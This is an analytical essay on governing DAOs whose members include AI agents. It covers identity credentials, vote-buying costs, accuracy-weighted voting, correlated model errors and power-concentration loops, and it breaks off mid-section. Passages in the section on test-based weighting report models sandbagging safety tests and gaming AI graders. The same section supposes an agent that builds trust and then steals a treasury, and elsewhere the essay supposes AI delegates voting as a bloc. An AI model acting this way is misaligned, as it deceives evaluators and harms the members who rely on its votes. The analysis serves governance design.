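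According to CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges*, buyers in China, where Worldcoin didn't operate, were paying people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere for iris scans. Worldcoin said it was mainly concerned about the sale of World IDs that had already been verified. A better scanner can't prevent such sales, because a real person completes the scan and then lets someone else use the credential.

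The buyers wanted free cryptocurrency rather than votes, so $30 may be a poor guide to what a vote would cost. EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project* describes more recent accusations by the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT that World exploited people in poor countries and allowed a black market in verified accounts to develop.

There is also a black market for accounts that have passed checks based on identity documents. According to research reported by SecurityBrief Asia, a bundle of someone's identity data might cost $30, while a cryptocurrency account that has already passed document and biometric checks sells for $200 to $400. The researchers think the higher price shows that many criminals struggle to pass the checks themselves. Verification therefore makes a false identity more expensive, but a determined buyer can still get one.

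The evidence on Human Passport is more limited. Some fake accounts got past the Passport-based check in Giveth's October 2025 funding rounds, but an attacker had much less to gain there than from taking over a large DAO.

### How expensive must a credential be?

Bennett and colleagues argue that identity checks deter an attack only if credentials cost more than the attacker expects to gain. For an attacker who is sure to win with enough votes, this means

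number of credentials needed × price of each > value of winning.

Suppose a DAO gives each verified person one vote, and an attacker proposes sending its $1 million treasury to themselves. If 2,000 members vote against the proposal and none vote for it, the attacker needs 2,001 credentials to pass it.

| Price of a credential | Total cost | Attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | $60,030 | $939,970 |
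| $300 | $600,300 | $399,700 |
| $500 | $1,000,500 | −$500 |

A price of $500 per credential is just enough to make the attack unprofitable. But if only 200 members vote, the attacker needs 201 credentials, and each would have to cost almost $5,000. Buying thousands of credentials at once might drive up the price or attract attention, but the attacker could reuse them in another DAO.

Identity checks are also supposed to protect quadratic voting from account splitting. Bennett and colleagues priced the attack on Uniswap at about $74,900 under quadratic voting. The next table adds the cost of a credential for each account, at an assumed price of $30, and shows how many tokens an attacker would need.

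| Credentials | Cost of credentials | Value of tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | $5.0 billion |
| 17 | $510 | $296 million |
| 1,000 | $30,000 | $5.0 million |
| 12,900 | $387,000 | $389,000 |

With one credential, the attack is practically impossible. With 17, it costs slightly less than the $302.6 million needed under one token, one vote. The cheapest combination is about 12,900 credentials at $30 each and tokens worth about as much as the credentials, for a total of $776,000. That is about ten times the cost without identity checks, but a small fraction of $302.6 million. Identity checks therefore protect quadratic voting well if an attacker can get only a few credentials, but not if thousands are for sale at this price.

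Like the original estimate, these figures may make the attack look too cheap, because they treat each delegate as a single holder.

Bennett and colleagues also suggest an identity quorum, under which a proposal needs votes in favor from a minimum number of verified people. This would prevent someone with many tokens but no supporters from passing a proposal. However, an attacker could meet a quorum of 1,000 people for $30,000, at the same price of $30 per person.

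### Linking agents to a verified human

World released AgentKit in March 2026. *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* (Snow, 2026) describes it as a toolkit that lets verified people delegate their identity to AI agents. An agent can then prove that a unique human is behind it. If a voting program could recognize which agents belonged to the same person, it could give them one shared vote, and the owner would gain no extra votes by making more copies.

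The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* (2026) reports that the number of agents using ERC-8004, a standard for identifying agents on blockchains, rose from 337 at the start of the year to nearly 130,000 by March. According to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*, World has since expanded access to AgentKit so that individuals can link their own agents.

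World introduced tools for banks in October 2026. According to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026), they combine agent verification with liveness checks, which test whether a real person is present. World named Bain Capital and VanEck Funds among its design partners but did not name any bank already using the tools (Abrams, 2026, *World launches World ID suite for banks*). These commercial uses also may not show how well the system would withstand an attack on a vote.

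A liveness check at every vote would make renting out a credential less convenient, because the owner would have to appear each time. It would also remove much of the benefit of having an agent vote for you. If the check happens only once, when the owner links the agent, someone else could control the agent from then on.

### What a verified person can still do

Even a perfect identity system can't stop a verified person from selling their vote. Under one person, one vote, a buyer can pay any voter instead of having to find large token holders. If the 2,000 voters in the example above had split 1,001 to 999, paying one person to switch sides would have produced a tie, and paying two would have reversed the result.

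Verified people can also hand their votes to agents that run on the same model and vote as a bloc. If 6,000 of a DAO's 10,000 verified members did this, the company that trains the model could influence a majority of the votes.

The DAO's identity records would show 6,000 separate people. To notice the problem, the DAO would also need to know which model each agent used, which members might not know or might not want to disclose.

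## Weighting by capability: the case for it and where it breaks

Even thousands of verified people can be poor judges of a proposal. Capability weighting is meant to address this by giving more votes to members who are right more often. Under certain conditions, a short mathematical formula gives the number of votes each member should have to maximize the group's chance of reaching the right answer.

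### The best weight for an independent voter

Suppose a group must answer a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, such as whether a proposal's code contains a serious bug. Yes and no are equally likely at the start, and everyone wants the right answer. Members' errors are independent, meaning that one member's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. For a member who is right with probability p, the best weight is

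ln(p/(1 − p)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) traces the result to Nitzan and Paroush, who published it in 1982. Shapley and Grofman gave the same formula in 1984, according to *Collective decision efficiency and optimal voting mechanisms* (2015).

The formula comes from multiplying odds. A human who is right 60% of the time makes three correct calls for every two mistakes, so their vote multiplies the odds that an option is right by 1.5. The vote of an AI that is right 90% of the time multiplies them by 9. If the AI votes yes and five such humans vote no, the odds are 9 to 1.5⁵, or 9 to 7.6, so yes has a 54% chance of being right. A sixth human voting no would change the odds to 9 to 11.4, making no more likely to be right. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the group can add up the weights on each side.

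| Accuracy | Factor applied to the odds | Weight | Equivalent number of 60% humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.405 | 1 |
| 75% | 3 | 1.099 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.197 | 5.4 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.595 | 11.3 |

The AI therefore outvotes five of these humans even when they all agree. A voter who is only as accurate as a coin flip gets no weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because the opposite of their vote is usually right.

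*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) repeats an example from Shapley and Grofman with two experts who are each right 90% of the time and three other voters who are each right 60% of the time. If everyone has one vote, the majority is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than either expert alone. If each expert has three votes and the others keep one each, the group is right 92.7% of the time, because the experts decide the outcome when they agree and the other three only break ties.

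Adding members can also make a group with equal votes less accurate. Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, cites a condition under which two independent newcomers are sure to help such a group: their optimal weights must add up to more than that of its best member. If the best member is an AI that is right 90% of the time, two newcomers with the same accuracy as each other must each be right more than 75% of the time to meet this condition. With optimal weights, any independent newcomer who is right more than half the time either helps or makes no difference.

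In practice, a group has to estimate p, and the formula is very sensitive when p is close to 1. An AI that is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of answering all 20 questions on a test correctly, and the formula would then give it infinite weight. A longer test helps, as does a limit on weights. Random errors in the weights may not matter much, since *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* concludes that even weights with such errors can correct for almost any mix of incompetent voters. That conclusion doesn't cover errors that members cause on purpose to get more votes.

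### Copies and shared mistakes

If ten copies of the 90% AI join the group and the group treats them as independent, their combined weight is 21.97, and it takes 55 unanimous humans to outvote them. But the copies all give the same answer, so they are still right only 90% of the time. A simple majority vote of the 55 humans would be right about 93% of the time if their errors are independent.

| How 55 humans and ten copies decide | Chance of the right answer |
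|---|---|
| Weigh the copies as ten independent voters | 90% |
| Ignore the copies and take a simple majority of the humans | 93% |
| Weigh the copies as one voter | 97% |

The group is most accurate when it counts the AI's information once, so that information is useful. If ten copies of the AI vote, the group counts the same information ten times and becomes less accurate than it would be without the AI. This can happen even if nobody made the copies to gain votes.

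Humans can also make the same mistakes. Strnad imagines 3,000 voters who are each right 52.5% of the time and one who is right 73.1% of the time. If they all vote independently, the group is right 99.7% of the time. But if the 3,000 all got their opinion from the same Discord post, their votes carry only as much information as one vote. A group that still counts them as 3,000 is right only 52.5% of the time, because just eleven of them are enough to outvote the more accurate voter.

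Strnad's solution is to weight each independent piece of information instead of each voter. To do this, a DAO would need to know which voters read the same post, use the same model or rely on the same news feed, and the voters may not know this themselves.

Different AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of test results, every pair of models agreed more often than the 12.7% expected by chance. Models from the same developer or with the same underlying design agreed more, as did more accurate models. A group that weights votes by accuracy may therefore give the most weight to the members whose mistakes overlap most.

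Models' errors also overlapped heavily in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they vary in exact proportion. The paper puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation r, averaging their forecasts reduces random error as much as averaging

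n/(1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasters would.

| Number of forecasters | Equivalent independent forecasters, AI models (r = 0.77) | Equivalent independent forecasters, humans (r = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 4.8 |

At these correlations, a hundred different AI models would be worth little more than one. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer models' errors may overlap less, but there is some reason to doubt this because more accurate models tend to make more similar errors.

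*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a direct remedy by letting 15 models vote. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes the poor result to correlated errors. Giving weaker models equal votes probably also contributed, and better weights might have closed some of the gap. Still, weighting by overall accuracy could not identify the one model that happened to be right when the rest were wrong.

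### Groups of doctors and AI models

If AI models make similar mistakes, a group might gain more from adding humans, who make different ones. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, 2025) tested this on 2,133 written medical cases. They used 40,762 diagnoses from physicians on an online platform and asked five AI models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for the five most likely diagnoses in each case.

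They combined the lists by giving a diagnosis one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on, then multiplying by the weight of the member who suggested it. They set the weights using a fifth of the cases as training data. Each member started with a weight of 1 and, for every case they got right, gained the fraction of the group that got it wrong. In a group of five, the only member to get a case right would gain 0.8, while four members who got it right would gain 0.2 each. Unlike the logarithmic formula, this rule gives members more credit for knowing what others don't.

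The researchers tested the weights on the remaining cases and repeated the procedure with different divisions of the data. Mixed groups were more accurate than individual physicians, individual models, and groups of only physicians or only models. Adding either of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

Four of the five models beat the average physician, yet adding a physician improved every model's results. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In the cases a model missed, a single physician had the correct diagnosis 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five physicians had it 55% to 65% of the time. A pair of AI models was also more likely to share the same wrong diagnosis than a physician paired with a model.

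The study supports mixed groups more strongly than it supports unequal votes. Weighting usually improved the results, but mixed groups with equal weights also generally beat individual physicians and models. Each AI model had its own weight, but the physicians all shared one because many had diagnosed too few cases to be weighted individually.

A mixed collective could easily have the same problem, since an agent can take a thousand-question test and most people won't. Suppose half the humans are right 70% of the time and the other half are guessing. Their correct weights are 0.847 and 0, but a shared weight based on their average accuracy would be 0.405. The best humans would lose more than half their voting weight because they had no individual test scores.

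Diagnosis also suits this kind of voting better than most DAO proposals do. There are tens of thousands of disorders to choose from, so a physician and an AI that are both wrong usually choose different ones, whereas on a yes-or-no question everyone who is wrong votes for the same option. Zöller and colleagues caution that their written cases may not represent real practice, where they expect the benefit to be no larger and perhaps smaller. The AI models in the study are far behind current ones, which probably miss fewer diagnoses.

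### Capability depends on the task

AI systems now forecast world events about as well as professionals. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI bots and human professionals predict outcomes such as company results and elections. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that bots can't copy them. On yes-or-no questions, it compares the median forecast of ten professionals with that of the ten best bots.

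In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20.03 points per question, where zero means the teams did equally well. In spring 2026 they trailed by 1.25 points over 99 questions, which is small enough to be due to chance. By summer the gap was 0.26 points, as Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The four highest-scoring individuals that summer were still human.

Other comparisons also show near parity. The organization behind the ForecastBench forecasting benchmark said in July 2026 that AI models had probably caught up with "superforecasters," people with exceptional records, though the human forecasts it used dated from 2024. On August 20, a bot led the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes one of the competing agents, reports these standings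 in *Tetlock Among the Machines*.

The tournaments also provide evidence for selecting voters by skill. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, far more than the top ten did. In spring, Metaculus chose the best bots using their results on other questions, so luck on the 99 shared questions can't explain their selection.

But Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) say in *TASTE* that a group that relied on this evidence to give AI and human members equal weight would get research decisions wrong. They tested whether AI models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The researchers scored AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals whose scores clearly differed and on which the researchers felt confident.

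The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and almost every other model was close to chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. Under the formula, a researcher's vote would have a weight of 1.208 and Fable 5's a weight of 0.405, so the researcher's vote would count about three times as much.

These weights are rough because the test used only 92 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for each model. Fable 5's weight could therefore be anywhere between zero and 0.85. The test also favors humans, because Baig and colleagues selected pairs on which human judgment was clear and treated that judgment as correct, even though a model that disagreed with the researchers might have been right.

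AI does better at other parts of research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models designed experiments for eight research problems, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same result. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), AI proposals matched the broad directions that researchers later took, but not their specific methods. These tests used different models and standards, so they can't be compared exactly, but a single score for "research ability" would still hide large differences between skills.

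A DAO vote often combines several tasks. UNIfication, Uniswap's proposal to charge a protocol fee, raised at least three questions: whether the code was safe, whether the fee would drive away people who supplied tokens, and whether those people should bear the cost. An AI might deserve a high weight on the first question and a modest one on the second. The third has no answer to check votes against, so the formula can't assign a weight. Strnad writes that in a DAO with economic goals, the right decision is arguably the one that maximizes the token's market price. That standard would answer the third question, but only by leaving out losses to people who own no tokens.

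### When a test decides votes

Developers already have commercial reasons to do well on benchmarks. If benchmark scores also determined who controlled a treasury, developers would have more reason to train on the benchmark's questions or tune their systems to its scoring. Scores could then rise without the AI voting any better.

How a test is run can also affect the score. R&D World reports that OpenAI's Astra model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle-like games, with an OpenAI-specific adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next. That may be a fair way to show what the model can do, but a group that treated the score as accuracy would give the model a weight of 6.9, about 17 times that of a human who is right 60% of the time. A setup that lowered the score to 90% would cut the model's weight by more than two thirds.

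If another AI grades the test, an agent could also gain votes by tailoring its answers to the grader. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when that isn't what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression.

A DAO could use members' voting records instead of tests. It would then need to know which past votes were right, and the easiest measure is whether they matched the result. In the DAOs that Cong and colleagues studied, 97.5% of proposals created by managers passed. An agent that voted yes on all of them without reading them would appear to be 97.5% accurate. Its weight would be 3.66, about nine times that of a human who is right 60% of the time.

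Even an accurate record doesn't show how a member will vote when its interests conflict with the group's. In the formula, p is the chance that someone votes for the right option, which depends on their motives as well as their skill. An agent could vote correctly on a thousand routine proposals to build up its weight, then use that weight to send the treasury to its owner. Strnad's model rules this out by assuming that everyone wants the right decision, which he acknowledges is a strong assumption.

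Agents may also have reasons to score badly on some tests. According to *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the latest International AI Safety Report points to evidence that some models have begun to underperform during safety testing. If a group gave votes for useful skills and took them away for dangerous ones, an agent would benefit from doing well on tests of useful skills and poorly on tests of dangerous ones.

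#### Who controls the test

Keeping questions secret makes them harder to train on. Sherburn hasn't released TasteVal's tasks, and Baig and colleagues share theirs only on request. But if members can't see the questions, they have to trust whoever wrote them. Two of the three researchers behind TASTE work for Anthropic, which makes Fable 5, the model with the highest score. There is no sign that they favored it, and another Anthropic model, Opus 5, scored near chance. Still, a group that set votes with such a test would let an AI developer influence how many votes its own products got.

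Under capability weighting, the choice between total and average score would also move votes from one member to another, though either is a defensible way to rank members. Metaculus ranks bots by total score, partly to reduce the role of luck. In spring 2026, one bot finished 41st because it had answered only 51 questions, although its average score would have put it in the top five.

Whoever runs the test must also keep updating it. Weights based on the 2025 forecasting results would have given bots far too few votes by spring 2026. More frequent tests would keep the weights current but use up secret questions faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

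Strnad discusses two ways to avoid a central test. In the first, a large token holder assigns its votes to independent delegates chosen for their knowledge and differing views. The investment firm a16z has done something similar with nonprofits, startups and university groups. A holder with 40% of the tokens would gain a lot from choosing well, but it would have to leave the delegates alone when they disagreed with it. Delegates who want to keep their positions may also try to please the holder.

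The second is a prediction market, where AI agents bet on which option is right. Airiau and colleagues proved that if traders respond to prices in a particular way, the market's answer approaches the result of a vote with the best weights. People don't behave like this, but developers could program AI agents to do so. The agents would then reveal their confidence through their bets, so no examiner would have to assign it. Strnad calls the idea "an exercise in imagination at this point." The agents would still need to know how accurate they were, and a market of agents with the same information would have the same problem as a vote among copies.

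### Should better judgment bring more votes?

Even a perfect test wouldn't settle whether people who know more should have more power. The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought they should. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argued that nearly everyone should have a vote, because everyone has interests to protect and people learn by taking part in politics. But he didn't think everyone's opinion was worth the same, so he proposed extra votes for people with more education or more demanding jobs. In an earlier pamphlet, he suggested one vote for an unskilled laborer, two for a skilled one, and five or six for a doctor or lawyer.

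Mill opposed giving extra votes for wealth itself. He wanted anyone, however poor, to be able to earn extra votes by passing an examination, and he insisted that educated people must never have enough votes to outvote everyone else. The logarithmic formula has no such limit. A group that followed Mill could give an AI agent more votes than a human, but it would have to prevent AI agents from holding a majority of the votes on their own.

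Jason Brennan makes a more forceful case in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that citizens shouldn't have to live under incompetently made decisions, just as a defendant shouldn't go to prison because the jurors ignored the evidence. In his view, voting exercises power over other people, so nobody has a right to do it badly. He considers several forms of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, including extra votes for people who pass a test and a council of experts that can veto bad laws.

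Brennan's concern is most serious when voters are less accurate than a coin flip. If each voter is right 45% of the time and their errors are independent, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Capability weighting would fix this if the group could identify the voters who do worse than chance and agree on what counts as wrong.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at making them, but he denies that this gives those people a right to rule. Your doctor may know what you should eat, but that doesn't entitle them to decide your meals. Estlund argues that political power needs a justification that all reasonable points of view could accept, and people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. Equal voting is easier to justify in this way because it doesn't single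 anyone out as a better judge.

He also objects that a test may select people with shared biases. Educated voters may know more but come disproportionately from certain social groups, and their biases could do more harm than their knowledge does good. Adjusting for race, class and gender might not correct a bias that nobody has identified yet. The evidence on AI errors makes this objection especially strong for groups of humans and AI agents. A test could select a hundred accurate agents with the same blind spot, and it would not reveal that blind spot if its questions didn't cover it.

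Brennan could reply that equal voting also lets biased people rule over others, and that the better system is whichever produces fairer results. This reply is strong when competence is easy to measure and people agree on the goal. For example, few people would want a majority vote to overrule a correct proof that a contract has a bug. The reply is much weaker for a question like who should pay Uniswap's fee, where people disagree mostly about whose losses matter.

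Expertise can also influence a decision without extra votes. An AI agent could point out the bug, explain it and let members check the code. Members could ignore its advice on questions where its owner had something to gain, which they can't do with votes it already holds. Nobody would need to calculate its exact accuracy or agree that it had a right to rule. This fits Estlund's view, but members might ignore good advice and lose the benefit of the AI's knowledge.

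They might also follow it too readily. If all 55 humans in the earlier example copied the AI's advice, the group would be right 90% of the time, compared with 93% if they ignored it. To reach 97%, they would have to keep their own judgments and count the AI's once. A group could ask members to record a view before seeing the advice, though some would still change their minds to match it. Zöller and colleagues note that people sometimes trust automated advice too much and sometimes reject it too quickly, but they didn't test how physicians would respond to the combined diagnosis.

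Strnad offers a compromise in which members have equal votes but choose how many to use. Suppose everyone has 1,000 votes and agrees to cast 100 for each unit of weight. A human who is right 60% of the time would cast about 41, and an AI that is right 90% of the time would cast about 220. If members judged their own accuracy correctly and their errors were independent, the result would be the same as with the best weights, and everyone would still have the right to cast all 1,000. The agreement works only if members keep to it. A human with 60% accuracy who cared more about winning than about being right could cast all 1,000 and outvote four of these AIs.

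## Feedback loops between votes, income and rules

Members with extra votes may be able to use them to get even more. This could happen in four ways, and the evidence for them varies.

| Loop | How power would grow | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Votes earn tokens or money, which buy more votes | Proofs for one kind of reward, and data from a few networks |
| Reputation | Well-known delegates attract more votes | Data from one political party and some DAOs |
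| Rules | Those who win a vote change how later votes work | Individual cases |
| Capability | Better agents earn more, which pays for better agents | Mostly argument |

### How shares grow

Suppose a group owns 10% of a DAO's tokens and everyone votes with all their tokens. If every holding grows by 5% per period, the group still has 10% of the votes after a hundred periods. The group gains voting share only if its holdings grow faster than everyone else's.

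Now suppose the group's holding grows at rate r₁ and everyone else's at r₂. In each period, the group's odds (its share divided by everyone else's) change by a factor of

(1 + r₁)/(1 + r₂).

If the group's tokens grow by 20% per period and everyone else's grow by 5%, the ratio of the group's tokens to the rest is multiplied by 1.20/1.05, or about 1.143, each period. The group starts with 10% of the tokens, a ratio of 1 to 9, so it reaches half after ln 9/ln 1.143, or about 16.5 periods.

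The group gets there sooner if votes increase its return, for example because it can vote itself grants. Suppose it earns one extra percentage point for every 5% of the tokens it holds. Its return is then 22% at the start and 30% once it has half the tokens.

| Periods | Share if everyone grows at 5% | Share at 20% against 5% | Share if votes also raise the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
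| 5 | 10% | 18% | 19% |
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 37% |
| 15 | 10% | 45% | 62% |
| 20 | 10% | 62% | 85% |

Only the tokens that members keep count toward their group's growth. Suppose a group holds 10% of the tokens and earns new ones equal to 20% of its holdings, while everyone else's holdings grow by 5%. If the group sells three quarters of its new tokens to pay its bills, it also grows by only 5%, so its share stays at 10%. An AI agent might have few expenses, or it might spend most of its income on computing. Because turnout in DAOs is low, a growing group could control the votes long before it owned half the tokens.

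### Staking rewards

The income loop is easiest to study in proof of stake, which many blockchains use to decide who adds the next block. The blockchain picks a coin holder at random, with a chance proportional to their coins, and pays them new coins. Each reward therefore makes the winner more likely to win again. Fanti, Kogan and colleagues (2018) warn of this "rich-get-richer effect" in *Compounding of Wealth in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies*.

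*Evolution of Shares in a Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrency* (Roşu and Saleh, 2020) proves that the rich don't get richer on average. In its example, ten investors hold one coin each, and one of them wins a reward of one coin. Each investor has a 10% chance of winning, which raises their share from 1/10 to 2/11, and a 90% chance of losing, which lowers it to 1/11. The possible gain is nine times the possible loss but one-ninth as likely, so the expected change is zero. A richer investor wins more often but loses a larger share whenever someone else wins.

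An investor's actual share can still end up far from where it started. If nobody trades and the reward never changes, the variance of the final share is

s(1 − s)/(N + 1),

where s is the initial share and N is the number of coins at the start, counting one reward as one coin. For someone with 10% of the coins, the standard deviation is 9 percentage points if there were 10 coins at the start, but only 0.95 points if there were 1,000.

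Fanti and colleagues work out how shares of Bitcoin would have changed if it had used proof of stake, given that it began with a single reward's worth of coins. Under their formula, someone who started with a third of the coins would have had about a 39% chance of ending up with less than a tenth, and a 9% chance of ending up with more than nine tenths. Luck would have concentrated the coins, even though richer holders would have had no advantage on average.

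Fanti and colleagues recommend starting with more coins or making rewards grow with the number of coins. When every reward is the same size, the first few are very large compared with the existing supply, so early luck matters most. Fanti and colleagues prove that making each reward a fixed percentage of the supply gives the smallest spread for a given total reward over a set period.

*Stability of shares in the Proof of Stake Protocol* (2022) considers rewards over periods of about a day. It finds that if these rewards continue forever, one random holder ends up with all the stake. Each holder's chance of becoming that monopolist equals their initial share, so expected shares stay constant even though a monopoly eventually forms.

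Small holders also face more risk relative to their holdings, although Roşu and Saleh describe poorer investors' shares as more stable. Their description is true in percentage points. With 1,000 coins at the start, the standard deviation of an investor's share is 0.31 points for someone with 1% of the coins and 0.95 points for someone with 10%. But 0.31 points is nearly a third of the small holding, while 0.95 points is less than a tenth of the large one.

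There is less evidence from real blockchains. Roşu and Saleh cite Irresberger's study of three cryptocurrencies, which found that concentration mostly stayed close to its starting level.

These results also assume that everyone stakes their coins. Suppose only half the coins are staked, and each year the blockchain creates new coins equal to 4% of the supply. In the first year, the stakers' holdings grow by 8% and everyone else's stay the same. If the others never stake, the stakers' share rises from 50% to about 66% after ten years. So if large holders are more likely to stake, their combined share of the coins grows.

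Roşu and Saleh caution against reading their result as support for stake-based governance in general. A block reward follows a fixed public formula, so winning it doesn't let anyone raise their own future returns, whereas members of a DAO can vote to raise theirs.

### Pay for delegates

Some DAOs pay their delegates. *Delegated Control, Agency Conflicts and Endogenous Governance Cycles in Token-Based Platforms* (Fabi, Laturnus and Rossello, 2026) reports that Uniswap pays up to $6,000 a month in UNI. A delegate who earned the maximum and kept all of it in UNI would take about 4,200 years to accumulate the $302.6 million of tokens that Bennett and colleagues estimate would match the votes on an average Uniswap proposal.

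Pay on this scale is too small to drive the income loop, but voters who control a treasury can gain far more. Humpy briefly won $24 million at Compound in COMP, a token that carries votes.

Lido pays only delegates with at least 1 million votes. In *Establish a Public Delegate Platform and Delegate Incentivization Program*, a discussion on Lido's forum, one member objected that an active delegate with 800,000 votes could not join the paid group. Lido's Delegate Oversight Committee reported there that seven delegates had qualified in the first quarter of 2026 and would share $75,000 equally. The cutoff favors delegates who already have many votes, but votes above it earn them no additional money.

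Paid delegates can also vote to keep being paid. *Lessons in Decentralized Governance*, a post on the Cardano blockchain's forum, describes this with a Uniswap member's phrase, "cartelized dividend." According to the post, every paid Uniswap delegate voted, but overall turnout fell until proposals only narrowly reached quorum. The payments may not have caused the drop in turnout.

Paying delegates could still be worthwhile if it made them better informed. Beccuti and Schneider (2026), in *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance*, model delegates who don't care about the result and study a proposal only if paid. A delegate who makes effort x is right with probability 1/2 + x, and the cost of that effort rises in proportion to x. Token holders favor delegates who make more effort, so each delegate's voting weight is proportional to their effort.

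With a fixed budget, adding delegates leaves less money for each. The table applies when the budget pays for a total effort of 1, delegates share it equally and vote honestly, and both answers are equally likely at the start.

| Delegates | Chance that each is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83% | 93% |
| 5 | 70% | 84% |
| 101 | 51% | 58% |
| 1,001 | 50.1% | 53% |

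Beccuti and Schneider prove that if the budget is fixed and everyone makes the same effort, then under any payment rule a growing group ends up doing no better than someone who picks the likelier answer without studying the proposal. A DAO could instead pay a few delegates well, but they would then have most of the votes as well as the money.

If the DAO divides the budget by voting weight, delegates get paid however they vote, so they have no financial reason to vote for what they think is right. Beccuti and Schneider therefore consider paying only the winning side, and only if it includes a majority of the delegates. Under some conditions, this makes honest voting the most profitable choice and leads delegates to put in more effort.

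But delegates could also collect the money by all voting the same way without reading anything, because they would all be on the winning side. Beccuti and Schneider acknowledge that dishonest outcomes like this may remain possible. AI delegates that run on the same model could end up voting this way without any agreement between their owners.

### Reputation and delegated votes

Germany's Pirate Party provides a clearer test of whether delegation concentrates power, because its members started with one vote each. They used LiquidFeedback, a website where members could delegate their votes to other members, who could pass them on. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) examined nearly 500,000 votes on 6,517 proposals, cast between August 2010 and November 2013.

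Delegations became more unequal over time. Fewer pairs of members delegated to each other, and more delegations went to "super-voters" who didn't delegate back. This could have happened because popular delegates attract more votes, or because a few members were more active. Kling and colleagues didn't separate the two explanations.

Super-voters rarely changed the results. Without delegations, 84.9% of the outcomes would have been the same. When super-voters had enough votes to decide an outcome, they did so only about a third of the time. They also sided with the majority more often than other members.

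Kling and colleagues suggest that super-voters were careful because their votes were public and members could withdraw delegations at any time, but warn that this restraint might not last. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) adds that there is still a case for spreading power more evenly even when super-voters act responsibly. Some party members were also worried, and many people stopped using the site after a debate about whether super-voters were democratic.

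Messias and Ide point out that large delegates in DAOs have an advantage because voting sites list them first. But delegates can also lose votes. *Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd?* finds that token holders in MakerDAO gave more votes to delegates who acted in their interests. Fabi and colleagues, who studied 31 DAOs, report considerable turnover among the most powerful delegates in the larger ones.

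#### When trust leads to abuse

Fabi and colleagues also model how a delegate might gain trust and then abuse it. The paper is an early draft. In the model, a new delegate works hard to build a reputation. Token holders can find out which of two delegates is better, but this costs them time or money, so they do it only if

chance of deciding the vote × chance of otherwise choosing the worse delegate × loss from that choice > cost of checking.

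As a delegate's reputation improves, holders expect to lose less and stop checking. A dishonest delegate then takes the treasury and loses the holders' support. A new delegate takes over, and the cycle starts again.

Holders in the model grow more trusting after each vote without an attack. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a delegate is dishonest, and that a dishonest delegate has a 30% chance of attacking at each vote. After five votes without an attack, they would lower their estimate to about 4%. But a patient AI agent could be waiting for a larger treasury. If holders knew that a dishonest agent would wait, the five votes without an attack would give them no reason to lower their estimate.

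Good work doesn't show that a delegate is honest either. In the model, a dishonest delegate has a reason to work harder than an honest one, because a larger treasury gives them more to steal. Fabi and colleagues show that delaying pay can help tell the two apart if delegates have permanent identities. Delayed pay doesn't work if a thief can return under a new name, which would be easy for someone running copies of an AI agent.

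Paying delegates in tokens also discourages theft, because an attack lowers the value of their own holdings. In simulations, these payments reduced the number of attacks, but beyond a point larger payments didn't reduce it further, because issuing more tokens made each one worth less.

### Changing the rules

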